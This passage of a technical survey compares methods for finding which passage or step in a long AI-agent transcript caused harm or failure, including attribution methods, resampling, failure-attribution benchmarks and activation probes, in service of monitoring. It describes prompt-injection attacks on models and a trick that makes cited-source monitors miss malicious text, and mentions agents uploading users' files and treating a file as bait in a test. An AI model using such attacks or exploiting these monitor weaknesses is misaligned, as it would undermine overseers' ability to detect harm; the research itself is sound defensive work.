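Adding up the shares within each step causes another error when steps differ greatly in length. Some gradient methods add up absolute values. In the example, a harmless token's error averages 0.0008 in absolute value, so a harmless file of 20,000 tokens would total 16, far more than the command's 0.6. Dividing by length corrects this, but it also lowers the score of a long step that contains a single decisive token.

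### Removing passages

*Leave-one-out* attribution removes one passage at a time and measures how much the probability of the output falls. It fails when the evidence appears more than once. An agent that uploads a user's files may leave evidence in the command, the tool's confirmation and its closing summary. If any one of these is enough for the monitor to flag the session, removing one doesn't lower the probability of a flag, and all three appear irrelevant. The method is also slow because the monitor rereads the session for each passage removed. Testing every step in a session of 500 steps averaging 1,000 tokens requires reading about 250 million tokens.

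The opposite approach gives the model one passage at a time and measures how likely the output is given only that passage. Repetition doesn't interfere with this method, and it takes little compute. But it misses evidence that appears only when passages are combined, such as the copied password, the networking tool and the nightly job in the earlier example.

*Shapley values* handle both cases. To compute them, we add the passages one at a time in a random order, record how much each one raises the probability, and average over many orders. If five identical passages can each produce the output alone, whichever comes first gets all the credit, so each gets a fifth on average. These shares also add up to a fixed total. Each order requires one model run per passage.

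Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use regression instead. The software draws many random selections of passages and records the probability of the output for each. It then fits

probability ≈ w_0 + w_1 e_1 + … + w_n e_n,

where e_i is 1 if the selection includes passage i and 0 if not. The weight w_i is the passage's estimated contribution. The fitting method, called lasso, penalises large weights, so most of them become exactly zero. This allows the software to use fewer selections than there are passages, provided that only a few passages matter.

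Repetition also weakens regression. If each selection keeps a random half of the passages and the evidence appears five times, only one selection in 32 leaves out all five copies. ContextCite usually uses 64 selections, so on average only two would lack the evidence, which is very little data for learning that the evidence matters.

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, reduce the computation by searching in groups. To find five passages among 200, their method starts with about ten groups, scores each group, keeps the best five, splits each in half and repeats. This takes about six rounds, and doubling the length of the text adds one more. A group's score is the highest of those given by several methods, including leave-one-out and Shapley values. The search depends on a group scoring high if it contains one important passage, and this may happen less reliably when the first groups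 are 50,000 tokens long.

### Tests on long documents

The TracLLM and AttnTrace studies tested these methods on the same attacks, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B. In one test, the researchers inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer at five places in documents averaging about 11,000 words. They divided each document into 100-word passages and used each method to select the five most responsible for the model's answer. In another, the model answered a question from 50 retrieved passages, including up to five false ones planted by an attacker. Precision is the share of selected passages that were malicious.

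| Method | Precision, inserted instructions | Precision, planted falsehoods | Seconds per document, inserted instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.06 | 0.33 | 9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 0.27 | 192 |
| Asking the model to cite its sources | 0.22 | 0.68 | 2 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 | 0.75 | 456 |
| Regression (ContextCite), 500 selections | 0.72 | 0.74 | 411 |
| Average attention | 0.77 | 0.75 | 2 |
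| One passage at a time | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 0.80 | 404 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.95 | 22 |

Leave-one-out did badly, as expected, because removing one of five copies of the same instruction leaves four in place. Testing one passage at a time did very well because each copy worked by itself. In another attack, two passages had to work together, with one naming Bob's favourite phrase and the other telling the model to answer with it. Testing passages singly found only 14% of these malicious passages, while TracLLM found 95%. This test used plain gradients, so the result is weak evidence of how well integrated gradients would do.

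Asking the model to cite its sources works better with a stronger model. GPT-4o reached a precision of 0.74 on the inserted instructions. But an attacker can interfere by adding an instruction not to cite the malicious text, which lowered precision to 0.56. A language-model monitor that names the step it considers harmful could be vulnerable to the same attack.

Attribution could reduce how much text a monitor has to read. In one AttnTrace test, DataSentinel, a detector of malicious instructions, flagged every long document, including the harmless ones. When it read only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, its false-alarm rate fell to 6%, and it missed between 0% and 21% of attacks, depending on their type.

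These documents were far shorter than a million-token transcript, and the malicious passages contained the wrong answer or an instruction to give it. AttnTrace also worked when it used Llama to explain answers that GPT-5 had written, probably because text this explicit would sway almost any model. By contrast, a monitor's rating of 4 out of 5 may rest on many weak cues that another model would weigh differently.

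### Resampling from a chosen step

To find out which step made a session go wrong, an operator can restore the session to the state just before a step, run the agent from there many times, and count how often harm follows. Repeating this from just after the step and comparing the two rates shows how much the step mattered. If the agent uploads the user's files in 5% of runs from before step 140 and 80% of runs from after it, the step raised the chance of harm by 75 percentage points.

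*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) uses resampling to measure the importance of sentences in a model's written reasoning. *Thought Branches* (2025) resamples repeatedly to measure a sentence's resilience, roughly how persistently its content returns when the model writes a new continuation. Resampling also works for single tokens and can identify *forking tokens*, where a different choice of word would probably have led to a different ending.

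Resampling doesn't use attention weights or gradients, so dilution doesn't distort it in the same way, but it takes a great deal of compute for long sessions. Testing each of 500 steps with 50 continuations, averaging 250 steps each, means running the agent for more than six million steps. If the chance of harm only rises during a session, the operator can repeatedly halve the range of steps to search and test about nine points instead of 500. But the chance can also fall, for example when an agent corrects a mistake, and halving may then lead to the wrong step.

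Chance variation can also make an irrelevant step look decisive. If harm follows about half the time, an estimate from 50 continuations has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Among 500 steps that change nothing, the largest apparent jump from one estimate to the next would be about 30 points. The operator should therefore run fresh continuations around any step chosen for its large jump. For these runs, the operator can restore files and databases, but usually not a live website or another person's behaviour.

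### The decisive error in agent logs

Having a language model read the log of a failed session and name the step that caused the failure takes less compute. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) set this task and introduced Who&When, a collection of logs from teams of agents. The correct answer is the earliest decisive error. A step is a decisive error if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, with all earlier steps unchanged and all later steps done properly.

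*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest scores on Who&When. On logs averaging 9 steps, the best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, named the right step 52.4% of the time. On logs averaging 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 39.3%. Every score on the longer logs is a multiple of 1/28, which suggests there were only 28 of these logs. In that case, Opus 4.8 was right on 11, and its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 24% to 58%.

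Long logs contain many mistakes that are not decisive. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had people mark every mistake in 50 failed sessions. They found an average of 7.6 per session, only one of which was decisive. The agents later repaired 62% of the others. A model asked to find the decisive mistake can therefore pick a real mistake and still be wrong.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest results by session length, from 1,140 failed sessions averaging 156 steps. The paper tests several methods with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, including one that gives it the whole log at once and another that goes through the log step by step. The paper's own method, RCTA, summarises the log in segments to pick out candidate steps, then retrieves the original text of those steps. It also checks whether the error was already present in any earlier instructions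 from one agent to another.

| Steps in the log | Whole log at once | Step by step | RCTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–63 | 21.4% | 13.4% | 34.8% |
| 64–129 | 6.2% | 3.3% | 18.5% |
| 130–172 | 2.8% | 2.8% | 21.2% |
| 173–220 | 0.9% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| 221–728 | 1.9% | 0.5% | 23.6% |

Reading the whole log at once was almost useless for logs longer than 130 steps, while RCTA's accuracy stayed near 20%. Stronger models do only slightly better. On a smaller set of 200 sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol found the right step in 17% of sessions when it read the whole log at once and in 30% with RCTA.

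Length is only part of the explanation, because the longer logs also came from different kinds of task. Travel-planning sessions alone give better evidence that length matters. Accuracy with the whole log fell from 10.1% for the third of sessions with the least text to 1.3% for the third with the most. But accuracy didn't consistently fall as more steps followed the error. The kind of task can also matter a lot. Qi and colleagues tested models that read the log directly on two sets of logs, both averaging about 29 steps, and the top scores were 52.5% on one set and 34.7% on the other.

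Smaller analyses also find that accuracy drops on long logs. On the longest quarter of sessions in *AgentProcessBench* (2026), accuracy at finding the first error fell by 11 to 22 percentage points, while accuracy at judging individual steps fell by 4 to 13. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) found no clear trend among shorter logs, but found that the exact step was very hard to identify in very long ones.

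The correct step is often uncertain. When two people labelled the same session for *LongRCA Bench*, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time and were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. The final labels went through expert review, so a method could score above 40%, but RCTA's overall 24.1% is closer to human performance than it looks.

Some failures have no decisive step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 43% of failed sessions went wrong gradually. For sessions with an identifiable first mistake, the best of six models found it in 26.8% of software tasks and 32.3% of computer-use tasks, where sessions averaged about 30 steps. On science tasks, which averaged 10 steps, the best model found it in 63.2%. GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 21.9% of the software tasks and came within three steps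 in 48.7%. Coming within three steps may be close enough for a reviewer who will read the surrounding text anyway.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is easier than locating it, but the models were poor at detection too. GPT-5.5 flagged 98% of the failed computer-use sessions, but its precision implies that it also flagged about 80% of the correct ones. On software tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the correct sessions but missed 68% of the failures.

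Training on labelled steps seems to help. Rahman and colleagues trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, to judge every step, and report that it located first mistakes better than the much larger models. Most steps are correct, so a model could score well by approving everything. To prevent this, they multiplied the share of correct steps it approved by the share of incorrect steps it caught, which gave a model that approved everything a score of zero on a failed session.

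Zheng and colleagues found that small models' activations contain more information about the failing step than their answers do. A probe on the activations of Qwen 7B picked the right step in 47.6% of the shorter logs, compared with 14.3% for the best prompt. On the longer logs, the figures were 28.6% and 7.1%. The researchers trained a separate probe at each of two places in every layer, dozens in all, and don't say how they chose which one to report. If they chose the one that did best on the test logs, the scores would be inflated.

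They also looked for attention heads that put most of their weight on the failing step, and connected these to the heads that write the answer. This raised Qwen 0.5B's accuracy on the shorter logs to 38.1%, from 23.8% with the best prompt. A few well-chosen heads may therefore be a better guide to the failing step than the average over all heads.

Nearly all of these logs record failed tasks, not deliberate harm. A command that uploads private files may be easier to locate than a mistaken assumption, because the command is harmful in itself. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in a separate safety audit, some in sessions where the agent completed its task. A search for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of these actions.

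### Turning internal activity into text

Attribution points to a place in a transcript but doesn't describe what the model was computing there. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its own internal activity into readable text, using a method called natural language autoencoders. The text might show, for example, that the agent was treating a file as bait in a test, even if it never wrote this down. Anthropic says that understanding a model's inner workings in plain language makes it easier to detect unsafe behaviour or dishonest reasoning.

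Long transcripts still need aggregation even with these descriptions. Describing every token of a million-token session would produce much more text than the session contains, so a monitor would have to select a few positions or search the descriptions automatically. Either approach could miss the decisive token or raise false alarms on harmless ones.
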